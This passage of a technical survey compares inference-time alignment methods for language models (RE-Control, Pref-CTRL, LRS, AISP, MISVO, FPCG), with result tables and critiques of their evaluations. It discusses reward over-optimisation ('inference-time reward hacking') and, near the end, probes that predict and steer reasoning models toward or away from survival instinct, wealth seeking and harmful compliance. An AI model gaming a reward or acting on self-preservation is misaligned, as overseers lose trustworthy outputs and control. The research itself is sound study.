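For the fixed-vector baseline, Kong and colleagues trained a linear model to predict the reward from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, then added its weights to the hidden state at every token. For the prompting baseline, they instructed the language model to give helpful, detailed and polite answers.

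| Method | Vicuna reward | Win rate | Hours | Falcon reward | Win rate | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 5.89 | 57.6% | 0.60 | 3.44 | 42.3% | 0.67 |
| Fixed vector | 5.91 | 64.3% | 0.65 | 3.45 | 52.6% | 0.56 |
| Prompting | 5.91 | 66.0% | 0.69 | 4.01 | 52.3% | 0.59 |
| ARGS | 5.46 | 72.3% | 47.4 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Controlled Decoding | 6.11 | 74.6% | 32.1 | 4.40 | 49.6% | 48.1 |
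| RE-Control | 6.21 | 75.6% | 0.85 | 3.51 | 58.0% | 1.93 |
| RE-Control and prompting | 6.27 | 80.3% | 0.93 | 4.08 | 62.6% | 2.00 |

The win rate is the share of 300 prompts on which GPT-4 rated the method's answer above the reply that crowd workers had preferred in the dataset. It does not directly compare the methods with each other. Vicuna won 57.6% of the time without any control.

On Vicuna, RE-Control leads Controlled Decoding by three prompts out of 300, so the two are effectively tied. Its lead over the fixed vector, about 34 prompts, is too large to attribute to chance. But RE-Control's critic differs from the fixed vector both in being nonlinear and in having learned from states throughout the answer, so the test does not show which difference helped.

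On Falcon, Controlled Decoding got a much higher reward than RE-Control but a lower win rate. Its answers were also more repetitive, which suggests it over-optimised the reward. Tuning may partly explain this, because Kong and colleagues chose RE-Control's step size and number of updates on 1,000 validation prompts but ran Controlled Decoding with default settings. A lower reward weight might have improved Controlled Decoding's answers.

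On Falcon, the fixed vector raised the average reward by only 0.01 but the win rate by 10 points, so at least one of these measures is a poor guide to how much the answers improved.

RE-Control also had a higher win rate than Controlled Decoding on SHP, where each answer is compared with the higher-rated of two Reddit comments. It reached 58.0% versus 41.0% with Vicuna, and 71.0% versus 64.0% with Llama-3 8B. With Vicuna, prompting alone nearly matched RE-Control at 56.6%, and combining the two reached 63.6%. The combination also did best on a separate set of harmful questions, using the critic trained on HH-RLHF.

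#### What the hours leave out

Based on the running times, RE-Control appears to be 38 times as fast as Controlled Decoding on Vicuna. Most of this advantage comes from the method, because Controlled Decoding has to evaluate ten candidates at every token. Some of it probably comes from the software, because Kong and colleagues ran both guided-decoding baselines with code from ARGS, which can't process several prompts at once, while RE-Control processed about 30 at a time.

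The RE-Control paper also compares the method with ARGS when both process one prompt at a time. With about 155 minutes of computing, RE-Control won 75% of comparisons and ARGS 62%. RE-Control's speed advantage over ARGS therefore does not come only from processing prompts in parallel.

The hours cover only generating the test answers. They exclude the time needed to collect data and train the critic, which Kanai and colleagues consider a drawback of the method. For SHP, RE-Control needed answers to 349,000 training prompts. Unmodified Vicuna took 0.13 hours to answer 1,000 test prompts, and at that rate the training answers alone would take about 45 hours. Scoring them and training the critic for 100 passes over the data would take additional time.

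A developer does this work only once for each model and reward. On SHP, ARGS took 22 hours per 1,000 prompts and RE-Control took 0.21, so RE-Control would make up the 45 hours after about 2,000 prompts. Controlled Decoding used the same critic, so leaving out the training time favours neither method in that comparison, but it does favour RE-Control over prompting, which needs no training.

RE-Control also earned a slightly higher average reward (6.21) than two versions of Vicuna fine-tuned with LoRA, one using PPO (6.09) and the other using DPO (6.05). Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. RE-Control has an advantage in the comparison with DPO because it optimises the measured reward directly and DPO does not. In later tests by Kanai and colleagues, RE-Control earned less reward than best-of-N.

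### Pref-CTRL: training on preference pairs

RE-Control's critic learns from one score per answer, although HH-RLHF and SHP both consist of preference pairs. Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, keep RE-Control's way of editing hidden states but add two terms to the critic's training loss:

margin loss = −log σ( V(preferred) − V(rejected) )

regulariser = ( V(generated) − V(preferred) )²

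Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and each V is the critic's score for the last hidden state of an answer. The margin loss is 0.69 if the preferred and rejected answers score the same, 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 higher, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

The regulariser keeps the critic's score for the model's own answer close to its score for the preferred one, which should discourage extreme values. It can also conflict with the original loss when the model's answer is much worse than the preferred one. The original loss then trains the critic to give that answer a low score, while the regulariser pulls the two scores together.

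UltraRM, the reward model in these experiments, had been trained on HH-RLHF and SHP, so RE-Control's critic had already learned from the preference pairs indirectly.

Ashrafi and colleagues reran RE-Control with its official code and tested both methods on 1,000 prompts from each dataset. As before, the win rate compares each answer with the dataset's preferred one. The table gives win rates according to GPT-5.1, the strongest of three judges, followed by average rewards.

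| Model and test | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL | DPO | RE-Control reward | Pref-CTRL reward | DPO reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 53.5% | 53.7% | 56.3% | −2.65 | −2.45 | −2.34 |
| Hermes-3 8B, SHP | 60.9% | 61.4% | 65.8% | −2.30 | −2.17 | −2.15 |
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 73.3% | 74.6% | 81.2% | −5.41 | −5.29 | −5.59 |
| Hermes-3 8B, HH-RLHF | 73.1% | 73.6% | 75.8% | −4.32 | −4.27 | −4.30 |

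Pref-CTRL beat RE-Control in every row, but by at most 1.3 points according to GPT-5.1. The paper marks all four gains as statistically significant, which is hard to accept for the first row, where the difference is about two prompts in 1,000. The largest gain came from a Llama judge, which put Pref-CTRL 6.7 points ahead on that same test. The large difference between the two judges' results gives little reason for confidence in the higher figure.

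DPO had the highest GPT-5.1 win rate in all four rows. On HH-RLHF with Vicuna, all three judges ranked DPO first, although it had the lowest reward. RE-Control's earlier reward lead over DPO therefore does not show that its answers were better.

The margin loss did not work reliably by itself. With Vicuna on HH-RLHF, it raised the average reward but lowered the win rate with all three judges, which again suggests over-optimisation. The regulariser alone, tested with Vicuna on SHP, lowered the reward. Only the two together improved on RE-Control throughout.

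Pref-CTRL also stayed about two points ahead of RE-Control on two datasets that neither critic had trained on. With Hermes on HH-RLHF, GPT-5.1 scored Pref-CTRL at 73.6% and best-of-N at 72.1%. CAST, a steering-vector method that acts only on certain prompts, reached 74.7%.

### Latent Reward Steering: editing a few sparse features

RE-Control's critic learned to predict which answers people would like. In *Latent Reward Steering* (LRS), Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to predict whether a reasoning model's final answer will be right. They also moved the edit from the pre-logit state to an earlier layer (layer 20 in the larger of their two models). RE-Control's edit influences later text only through the next token the model samples, while an edit at an earlier layer also changes stored states that the model uses to generate later tokens.

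LRS does not follow the gradient through all the dimensions of the hidden state. It first uses a sparse autoencoder to reduce the state to a few feature activations z, only 10 for the model with 7 billion parameters and 5 for the one with 1.5 billion. LRS then repeats the update

z ← z + α ∇R(z) / ‖∇R(z)‖

up to four times, where R is the predicted probability of a right answer. Dividing by the gradient's length makes every step exactly α long. With the gradient (6, −2) from the earlier example and α = 0.1, the step is (0.095, −0.032), and it would be just as long near the peak, where RE-Control's steps shrink.

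Finally, LRS converts the change in z back into a change in the hidden state:

h′ = h + Δz W_dec

Since the decoder matrix W_dec has one direction per feature, every edit is a combination of only 10 directions, or 5 in the smaller model. This limits how far an inaccurate critic can push the state in unnatural directions, but it also rules out any correction that these features can't express.

The critic was trained on whole sequences of z, with every position labelled by whether the final answer was right. During generation, LRS gives it only the current z to save time. Li and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, which may make the predictions less accurate.

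#### Steering only fragile states

LRS steers a token only if R is low (below 0.9 in most settings) or if the most likely option for the previous token had a probability below about 0.72. On a sample of 200 problems, it steered 28% of tokens and took 1.35 times as long as ordinary generation. The table gives the accuracy of the larger model, Open-Reasoner-7B. The prompting column shows the better of two baselines, a request for step-by-step reasoning and a prompt with five worked examples.

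| Test | No steering | Prompting | Steering every token | Selective steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.4% | 81.4% | 83.0% | 83.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 65.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 32.3% | 38.4% | 30.8% | 39.4% |
| Inequalities | 46.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% |

Selective steering raised accuracy on every test, while steering every token lowered it on two. On the smaller model, selective steering raised accuracy on all six tests, by 1.6 to 10 points, while steering every token lowered it on five. As with the word-level critics that guide only uncertain tokens, much of the benefit seems to come from leaving most tokens unsteered.

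Some of the gains are small. A ten-point gain on AIME is only three more correct answers. The combined evidence is stronger, since across 398 problems steering corrected 69 wrong answers and spoiled 31 right ones.

However, Li and colleagues used different settings for each test and model, ranging from one step of 0.1 to four steps of 1.15. If they chose the settings that scored best on the test problems, the gains are inflated, because even a useless edit changes some answers and trying many settings will eventually produce a gain by chance. The main comparison also leaves out majority voting and edits in random directions. Testing random edits would show whether the critic's gradient matters or whether any disturbance at uncertain points would help.

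With steering, the model solved an AIME problem that it got wrong without steering. In the problem, nine players each choose chocolate, vanilla or strawberry. Chocolate must be more popular than vanilla, and vanilla more popular than strawberry, and each flavour must be chosen at least once. The unsteered model accepted only the split 5, 3, 1 and counted 504 ways to choose. The steered model also found 6, 2, 1 and 4, 3, 2, which gave the correct total of 2,016. Based on GPT-4o's labels of the reasoning, the share of solutions in which the model corrected its course was 20 percentage points higher with steering.

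A critic trained only on final answers cannot distinguish sound reasoning from flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. On one inequality problem, the steered model chose the right relation but relied on the false claim that none of three cube roots could exceed 1. The problem allows the values 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and one of the roots is then the cube root of 1.7, which exceeds 1.

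## AISP and MISVO: hidden-state edits searched for each prompt, against best-of-N

AISP and MISVO search for new hidden-state edits on every prompt, so they don't need a critic like RE-Control's, which must first be trained on many thousands of scored answers. Both methods generate a batch of answers with edited hidden states, score the finished answers with a reward model, adjust the edits and repeat.

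Best-of-N draws all its answers from the unmodified model, whereas AISP and MISVO can use the scores of early answers to improve later ones. Their added complexity is worthwhile only if they find better answers than best-of-N does with the same budget.

### How AISP shifts the noise

*Test-Time Alignment of LLMs via Sampling-Based Optimal Control in Pre-Logit Space* (Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) introduced adaptive importance sampling on pre-logits (AISP). AISP gives each position t in the answer its own edit uₜ, initially zero. In each round, it draws n sequences of noise vectors, one for each answer. The vector vᵢ,ₜ for answer i at position t comes from a normal distribution with mean uₜ and variance σ² in every dimension. The model adds this vector to its pre-logit state and picks the most likely token, so the answers differ only because of the noise.

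The reward model then gives each finished answer a reward Rᵢ, which AISP turns into a weight:

wᵢ = exp( Rᵢ/λ − cᵢ ) / Σⱼ exp( Rⱼ/λ − cⱼ )

cᵢ = ((1 − α)/σ²) Σₜ uₜ · vᵢ,ₜ

The new edit at each position is the weighted average of the noise vectors:

uₜ ← Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ,ₜ

In the first round every cᵢ is zero, so the weights depend only on the rewards. In later rounds, cᵢ lowers the weight of noise that points the same way as the current edit, because AISP draws such noise more often. Setting α close to 1 weakens this correction and lets the edits grow.

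Suppose the first round produces three answers, and the pre-logit state has two dimensions:

| Answer | Reward | Noise at the first token | Weight, λ = 1 | Weight, λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 0) | 9% | 0.1% |
| B | 2 | (0, 1) | 24% | 3% |
| C | 3 | (−1, 1) | 67% | 96% |
| New edit | | | (−0.58, 0.91) | (−0.96, 1.00) |

With λ = 0.3, the new edit is almost exactly the noise that produced answer C, including any part of that noise that didn't contribute to C's high reward.

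The weights come from the reward-tilted target, applied to noise sequences instead of text. AISP cannot sample from this target directly, so it approximates the target with the closest normal distribution, whose mean is the average noise under the target. AISP uses the weighted average to estimate that mean. Kanai and colleagues took this procedure from control theory, where earlier researchers had applied it to autonomous driving.

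As λ approaches zero, the best answer gets all the weight. After a single round, the new edit is the noise that produced that answer, and the model reproduces the answer when it uses the edit. AISP is then equivalent to best-of-N, except that the candidates come from noise and greedy decoding instead of ordinary sampling. Kanai and colleagues also ran this noise-based best-of-N with 1,024 answers. It earned a higher reward than ordinary best-of-N in 7 of 12 settings and a lower one in 5, so noise alone gives no clear advantage. If AISP does better, it must be because it shifts the noise between rounds.

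RE-Control computes each edit from the current hidden state, whereas AISP's edit at position 20, for example, is the same whatever the first 19 tokens were. An AISP edit that improved one answer may therefore do nothing for an answer that began differently.

### AISP against best-of-N, ARGS and RE-Control

The main tests used 1,000 prompts from each of SHP and HH-RLHF. AISP generated 32 answers in each of 32 rounds, and best-of-N generated the same total of 1,024. The table gives average rewards when the 13-billion-parameter UltraRM guided the search.

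| Model and test | Best-of-1,024 | AISP | ARGS | RE-Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SHP | −2.38 | −1.39 | −3.94 | −9.28 |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | −1.78 | −1.46 | −11.97 | −5.67 |
| Gemma-3 4B, SHP | −3.43 | −2.39 | −7.08 | −9.97 |
| Llama-3-8B, HH-RLHF | −2.62 | −2.45 | −9.27 | −7.54 |
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | −3.08 | −2.86 | −11.53 | −4.43 |
| Gemma-3 4B, HH-RLHF | −2.60 | −2.18 | −11.11 | −9.00 |

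AISP beat best-of-N in every row, by 0.53 on average. UltraRM both guided the search and judged the answers, so AISP had optimised the same score used to evaluate it. In six further settings, a different reward model, Eurus, guided the search and UltraRM only judged the answers. AISP still beat best-of-N in all six, but its average lead shrank to 0.20.

With GPT-4 as the judge, AISP's answers won 43% of comparisons against best-of-N's and lost 38%, averaged over the 12 settings, and the rest were draws. Each setting used 100 prompts and three trials. With Llama-3-8B and UltraRM on HH-RLHF, AISP had the higher reward, but each method won 41% of the comparisons.

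The clearest evidence that AISP can find better answers comes from HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A reward model guided the search, but correctness was checked by running the programs. Llama-3-8B solved 41.4% of the problems with AISP and 34.1% with best-of-N. With a longer answer limit and Eurus as the reward model, the figures were 43.9% and 39.0%. On the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, AISP led by only 67.5% to 66.0%.

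AISP needs many rounds to outperform best-of-N. On SHP with Llama-3-8B, it trailed best-of-N in the early rounds and overtook it later. In a separate comparison with 512 answers per prompt, AISP had the higher reward in 7 of 12 settings, tied in 2 and had the lower reward in 3.

The comparisons with ARGS and RE-Control are less informative. ARGS had to score fragments with a reward model trained on complete answers, and with Vicuna it produced text almost unrelated to the prompt. RE-Control produced one answer per prompt, while AISP could choose the best of 1,024. Kanai and colleagues tuned the learning rate of RE-Control's critic but left the method's other settings at the values in the published code, although the size and number of its updates strongly affect the results.

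In one test, RE-Control hardly changed the model. Its KL divergence from the original was only 0.17, compared with 79 for ARGS and 91 for AISP at its usual settings. Its low reward is therefore weak evidence about how well a critic's gradient could work. Drawing many answers from RE-Control and keeping the best would have been a fairer test.

AISP often drifts farther than necessary to reach the same reward. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cut its KL divergence from 141 to 19 on 100 SHP prompts, while the reward stayed at about −2.1. A stronger penalty brought the divergence down to 3, but the reward fell to −3.4.

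### How MISVO finds a direction

Entesari and colleagues introduced Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization (MISVO) in September 2026. Like AISP, it gives each position its own edit and applies that edit regardless of the preceding text. Unlike AISP, it samples tokens in the ordinary way and learns from those tokens rather than from noise given to the model.

After each round of K answers, MISVO computes a direction for every position:

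gₜ = (1/K) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄ᵢ) Wᵀ( eᵢ,ₜ − pᵢ,ₜ )

R̄ᵢ is the average reward of the other K − 1 answers. The vector eᵢ,ₜ is 1 at the token the model drew and 0 elsewhere, and pᵢ,ₜ contains the probabilities it drew from. Multiplying eᵢ,ₜ − pᵢ,ₜ by Wᵀ gives the drawn token's row of W minus the probability-weighted average of all rows. Moving the pre-logit state in that direction makes the drawn token more likely.

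Suppose four answers get rewards of 2, 4, 6 and 8. MISVO compares each reward with the average of the other three. The 8 is 4 above that average, so MISVO makes that answer's tokens more likely, and the 2 is 4 below, so MISVO makes that answer's tokens less likely. The two middle answers count a third as much.

This is the REINFORCE estimator from reinforcement learning, applied to one prompt at a time. It needs only a number for each finished answer, so the reward can come from a program that runs unit tests. When all answers get the same reward, every difference is zero and the estimator does not change the edit. AISP would weight such answers equally in the first round and move to the average of their noise, which is a small step in a random direction.

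### Two edits of the same length

Rewards alone could push the edits far from the original model, so MISVO also charges for each edit. The simplest charge is ½‖u‖², which depends only on the edit's length. AISP's objective penalises length in this way. MISVO instead uses

penalty = ½ Var( (Wu)ⱼ ), with token j drawn from the original probabilities

The vector Wu contains the change in every token's logit. Its variance is zero if all logits rise by the same amount, and it is large if the edit raises some likely tokens relative to others.

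The weather words show the difference from a penalty on length. Suppose the state has three dimensions, and a step of length 1 along each has a different effect on the logits:

| Edit of length 1 | Sunny | Rainy | Uncertain | MISVO's penalty | True KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises every logit by 2 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0 | 0 |
| Raises only "sunny" by 2 | 94% | 5% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.21 |
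| Raises only "uncertain" by 2 | 42% | 16% | 42% | 0.16 | 0.39 |

A penalty on length would be 0.5 for each of these edits, including the one that changes nothing. MISVO's penalty is correctly zero for that edit, but it ranks the other two in the wrong order because it approximates the KL divergence only for small edits. If the last edit were a tenth as long, the penalty would be 0.0016 and the true divergence 0.0018.

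In matrix form, the penalty is ½ uᵀFu, where F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W is the Fisher information matrix. It describes how sensitive the token probabilities are to each direction in the hidden state. The full update is then

uₜ ← uₜ + η( gₜ − λFₜuₜ )

where η is the step size and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MISVO estimates Fₜ from the first round, before it has made any edits, and keeps that estimate for the rest of the search. This leaves out two effects. The sensitivity changes as the edits grow, and changing one token also changes the prefixes from which the model writes later tokens. Entesari and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the penalty's gradient shrinks with the square of the edits' size, which gives no guarantee for large ones.

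In their test on 500 SHP prompts with LFM2.5-1.2B, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, keeping the first estimate of the matrix gave a reward of 9.26. Recomputing the matrix for the steered model in every round gave 8.92.

This form of the penalty suits only edits to the pre-logit state. For an edit at an earlier layer, the penalty would also have to account for how the later layers transform the edit, as *FishBack* (2026) explains.

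### Results with equal numbers of answers

Entesari and colleagues tested all three methods on 500 preference prompts from SHP and 120 problems from MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks. For code, the reward was the share of unit tests passed. Each method generated 256 answers per prompt with the two smaller models and 1,024 with the two larger ones. The score is that of the best answer found at any point in the search, averaged over three runs. For code, the table shows the better of two AISP settings.

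| Model and test | Best-of-N | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B, SHP | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 |
| Gemma-3 4B, SHP | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 |
| Llama-3-8B, SHP | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 |
| Phi-4 14B, SHP | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B, code | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemma-3 4B, code | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, code | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |

Both searches beat best-of-N on preference data with every model. This confirms the earlier result for AISP, using new models and a different reward model. MISVO got higher rewards than AISP with three of the four models. AISP's lead with the fourth, Llama-3-8B, is uncertain because MISVO's reward varied between runs by more than the difference between the two methods.

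The code results are weaker. The paper reports that MISVO leads on all three models, but its figures show a tie with best-of-N on Llama-3-8B. MISVO therefore won outright in five of the seven settings, not six. Its gains on the other two code models are 3.6 and 2.2 points, or about four and three problems out of 120. Its scores varied by 2 to 3 points between runs, so chance could explain much of these gains.

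AISP did worse than best-of-N on two of the three code models, although it had done better on HumanEval. One possible reason is that many programs pass the same share of a few unit tests and so get the same reward, which leaves AISP little to learn from, whereas a reward model gives almost every answer a different score. Tuning may also have contributed, because Entesari and colleagues used the same AISP settings across models, while Kanai and colleagues had adjusted them for each pair of model and reward model.

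#### How far the edits moved the model

Entesari and colleagues also measured how far each search had moved LFM2.5-1.2B by its last round, using 100 SHP prompts. They summed the KL divergence between the steered and original probabilities over every token in answers written by the original model.

| Method | Reward | Length of the edits | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
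| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| MISVO without a penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| MISVO with a penalty on length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| Best-of-256 | 8.89 | no edits | not measured |

MISVO's penalty shortened the edits by only 28% but cut the KL divergence by 71%. It mostly removed the parts of the edits that disturbed the token probabilities, as intended. The reward did not fall and may have improved.

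AISP's edits were almost eight times as long as MISVO's. Accumulated noise probably explains part of the difference, since AISP adds the winning answers' noise in every dimension, while MISVO moves only in directions that change the probability of tokens it has sampled. With this model, the average reward of AISP's answers fell in later rounds, which suggests the edits had grown too large.

The penalty on length kept the model close to the original, but the resulting reward was lower than with best-of-N. The paper reports only one setting for the penalty, so this result does not show that such a penalty must fail. A weaker one might have allowed more useful edits.

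MISVO is "minimally invasive" only in comparison with other edits. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula from the first section, which earlier researchers had treated as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N, is an upper limit. For N = 256 the limit is 4.5, and the true value can be much lower. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds 0.69, however many samples it draws. MISVO's 47.5 is more than ten times the limit for best-of-256. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because MISVO's measures changes along the original model's answers, while the limit applies to the distribution of answers that best-of-N returns. But the gap is so large that MISVO very probably departs much farther from the original model.

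#### The judge was also the guide

A large departure matters more if the reward is unreliable. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the KL divergence keeps rising along with the measured reward during over-optimisation. Entesari and colleagues cannot tell whether MISVO over-optimised on preference data, because the same reward model guided the search and judged the result.

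That reward model was also small, with 0.6 billion parameters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduced it, reports that it averaged 61.3 on a demanding test of picking the best answer, compared with 78.2 for a version with 8 billion parameters. On factual questions, the scores were 58.2 and 79.8. An answer that the smaller model scores 0.6 points higher may therefore not be better.

MISVO's answers were about as varied and as closely related to their prompts as those from best-of-N. These checks would detect repetition or a change of subject, but not a confident false statement. Kanai and colleagues ran a comparison using GPT-4 for AISP, but MISVO's preference results include no such comparison.

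On code, the unit tests both guided the search and provided the final score. They are better evidence than a reward model's score, because a program either passes a test or doesn't. But the pass rates measure only how well each method finds programs that pass those tests. A user would need the tests before asking for the program, and a program that passes them could still fail on other inputs.

#### Equal answers, unequal time and memory

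Best-of-N can write all its answers at once, while AISP and MISVO have to finish and score one round before they start the next. These are the average costs per SHP prompt on one H200 graphics processor, with 256 answers of up to 512 tokens:

| Method | LFM2.5-1.2B, time | Memory | Gemma-3 4B, time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 24 s | 3.7 GB | 79 s | 12.2 GB |
| AISP | 43 s | 3.5 GB | 196 s | 10.5 GB |
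| MISVO | 49 s | 10.7 GB | 167 s | 38.8 GB |

MISVO took about twice as long as best-of-N and used three times as much memory, because it stores the hidden states of the first round and works with vectors as long as the vocabulary. In the same time, best-of-N could have written more than 500 answers instead of 256, but Entesari and colleagues did not test this. The highest reward rises slowly as N grows, so the extra answers might not have been enough to match MISVO on preference data. They could more easily have matched its small gains on code.

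Processing several prompts together reduces AISP's time per prompt. Kanai and colleagues ran AISP on four prompts at a time, with eight answers for each, and compared it with best-of-32 on one prompt at a time. AISP took 9.4 seconds per prompt and best-of-32 took 6.8. Grouping prompts of similar length cut AISP's time to 7.4 seconds. Batching helps a service with many waiting prompts, but not a single user who wants one answer quickly.

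A search that needs only a few answers could even take less compute than best-of-N. The earlier paper *Seek in the Dark* (2025) presents LatentSeek, which also uses a policy gradient to search hidden representations for each prompt. It reports that LatentSeek beat best-of-10 on mathematics, although best-of-10 processed at least five times as many sequences. Across five models, average accuracy on MATH-500 was 50.5% with LatentSeek, up from 47.3% with best-of-10. The average gain on GSM8K was 10.5 points, but most of it came from one small model that scored only 7.7% with best-of-10. The other four models gained about 4 points on average.

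## Future Probe Controlled Generation: hidden states used to choose between sentences

AISP and MISVO search for edits to the hidden states, but a developer can also use the hidden states to guide generation without changing them. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) does this with Future Probe Controlled Generation (FPCG). FPCG samples several candidate sentences from a reasoning model, uses a probe on the model's hidden states to predict what behavior each one would lead to, and keeps the one with the best prediction. It is therefore a form of guided decoding in which the critic is a probe on the hidden states of the model being guided.

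### Resampling from every sentence

A reasoning model often behaves differently when given the same prompt more than once. Kortukov and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt from four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and checked them for six behaviours, such as complying with a harmful request. Depending on the model and the behaviour, 23% to 88% of prompts produced some responses that showed the behaviour and some that didn't.

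To find out when a response becomes likely to show the behaviour, the researchers cut each response after every sentence, had the model complete each prefix at least ten times, and counted the completions that showed the behaviour. If 7 of 10 completions comply with a harmful request, the prefix gets the label 0.7. The label estimates the prefix's value as defined in the first section, with a reward of 1 for the behaviour and 0 otherwise. Math-Shepherd's rollouts work in much the same way.

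In one example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a 70% chance of complying after a first sentence that began "Okay, so I need to" and a 40% chance after one that began "Alright, so I need to". Some of that difference may be sampling noise, but it suggests that trivial changes in wording can affect compliance. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), which inspired this analysis, found single tokens after which GPT-3.5's confidence in a final answer jumped from low to high.

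Resampling is too slow for a deployed model. A 40-sentence response needs at least 400 completions, and ten such responses to one prompt need at least 4,000. Kortukov and colleagues used resampling to study when models decide, and to label the data for training and testing their probes.

### Predicting the outcome from a hidden state

The probe takes the hidden state h at the end of a sentence, from a layer in the middle or later part of the model, and predicts the label:

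predicted chance = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ is the logistic function, and w and b are the weights and constant learned in training. For each behaviour, the probe was trained on 100 prompts and tested on 100 others.

The probe's predictions missed the labels by 0.2 to 0.3 on average for the three multiple-choice behaviours, and typically by 0.1 to 0.2 for the three with free-form answers. Part of this error comes from noise in the labels. If the true chance of a behaviour is 50%, a label based on ten completions is off by 0.12 on average, so even a perfect probe would appear to miss by that much.

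The probe was also 64% to 91% accurate at identifying whether the behaviour was more likely than not. High accuracy is easy to reach when a behaviour is rare. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose the wealth-seeking option only 7.7% of the time, so always predicting "unlikely" would be right for most prefixes. The probe's average error is better evidence, because in every setting it was clearly lower than the error from always guessing the average label.

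Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave reasoning models harmful requests and found that hidden states can be better than the written reasoning for predicting whether the answer will be safe. On three benchmarks with one 7-billion-parameter model, a linear probe on the hidden states had F1 scores of 69 to 74, compared with 52 to 65 for the best monitor that read only the text. (F1 combines the share of safe answers a monitor identifies with the share of its "safe" predictions that are correct.) The probe could use states from the first 20 sentences of reasoning to predict the safety of an answer that came up to 50 sentences later.

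The probe's advantage was less clear on two other models. It still had the highest F1, but on a measure that covers all decision thresholds, a text classifier did slightly better on one model and clearly better on the other.

Hidden states may also have less of an advantage over text for predicting events further ahead. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models write 2,000 stories and trained probes to predict what kinds of event would follow, such as a change in a relationship. The probes did better than chance for at least the next four events, but their lead over predictors that used only the preceding text was significant only for the next event.

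### Detecting a behaviour and predicting one

A model that has written "This request might be illegal" may be about to refuse, but a probe trained on finished refusals could miss this. Kortukov and colleagues therefore distinguish detection features, which reflect a behaviour already in the text, from prediction features, which reflect one to come. They argue that most steering vectors rely on detection features, because developers compute the vectors from answers that already show the behaviour.

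To test the distinction, the researchers trained a second probe of the same kind on hidden states from final answers only. They compared the two probes on the early, middle and late parts of the reasoning and on the final answer. The second probe predicted the outcome much less accurately for all six behaviours, but the gap narrowed in the last third of the reasoning and vanished in the final answer.

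This shows that a detector trained on final answers works poorly during the reasoning. It is weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that the model represents present and future behaviour separately. The second probe had fewer training examples, and none of them came from the reasoning. Its labels were also probably close to 0 or 1, since little remains undecided once the model is writing its answer. The probe could have failed for these reasons even if the model used much the same features for present and future behaviour.

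*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found a related distinction among the sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma-2. Input features respond to particular tokens in the text, while output features influence what the model writes next. Strengthening a feature that responded to the word "primary" just made the model repeat "school". Features with a strong effect on the output steered the model better and produced more fluent text.

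### Choosing among ten sentences

FPCG builds a response as follows:

1. The model writes ten candidates for the next sentence.
2. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of each candidate and predicts the chance of the behaviour.
3. FPCG keeps the candidate with the highest chance, or the lowest if the aim is to prevent the behaviour.
4. The process repeats until the response is complete.

For this step, Kortukov and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, which was slightly more accurate. Because the method only ranks candidates, it can use any kind of predictor, including one that doesn't provide a single direction to use as a steering vector.

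Suppose half of the model's possible first sentences lead to a 70% chance of compliance and the other half to 40%. Without guidance, the model complies 55% of the time. Ten candidates will almost certainly include a safer one, so choosing the first sentence with an accurate probe can cut the chance of compliance to 40%. Choosing later sentences the same way can reduce it further.

FPCG closely resembles the block version of Controlled Decoding, with a sentence as the block. It also resembles the safety filter of Einbinder and colleagues, but that filter accepts any token that is safe enough, while FPCG always picks the sentence with the most extreme probe score.

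The table gives the share of answers that showed each behaviour on 100 test prompts. Each cell lists the shares with steering against the behaviour, without steering, and with steering toward it.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek 8B | Qwen3-14B | gpt-oss-20b | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring immediate rewards | 5 / 46 / 89% | 4 / 26 / 77% | 10 / 24 / 60% | 3 / 18 / 69% |
| Seeking wealth | 15 / 43 / 81% | 5 / 13 / 39% | 6 / 8 / 25% | 4 / 13 / 32% |
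| Survival instinct | 23 / 47 / 78% | 33 / 50 / 70% | 35 / 52 / 63% | 20 / 41 / 70% |
| Complying with harmful requests | 29 / 70 / 90% | 36 / 48 / 72% | 3 / 16 / 43% | 32 / 52 / 66% |
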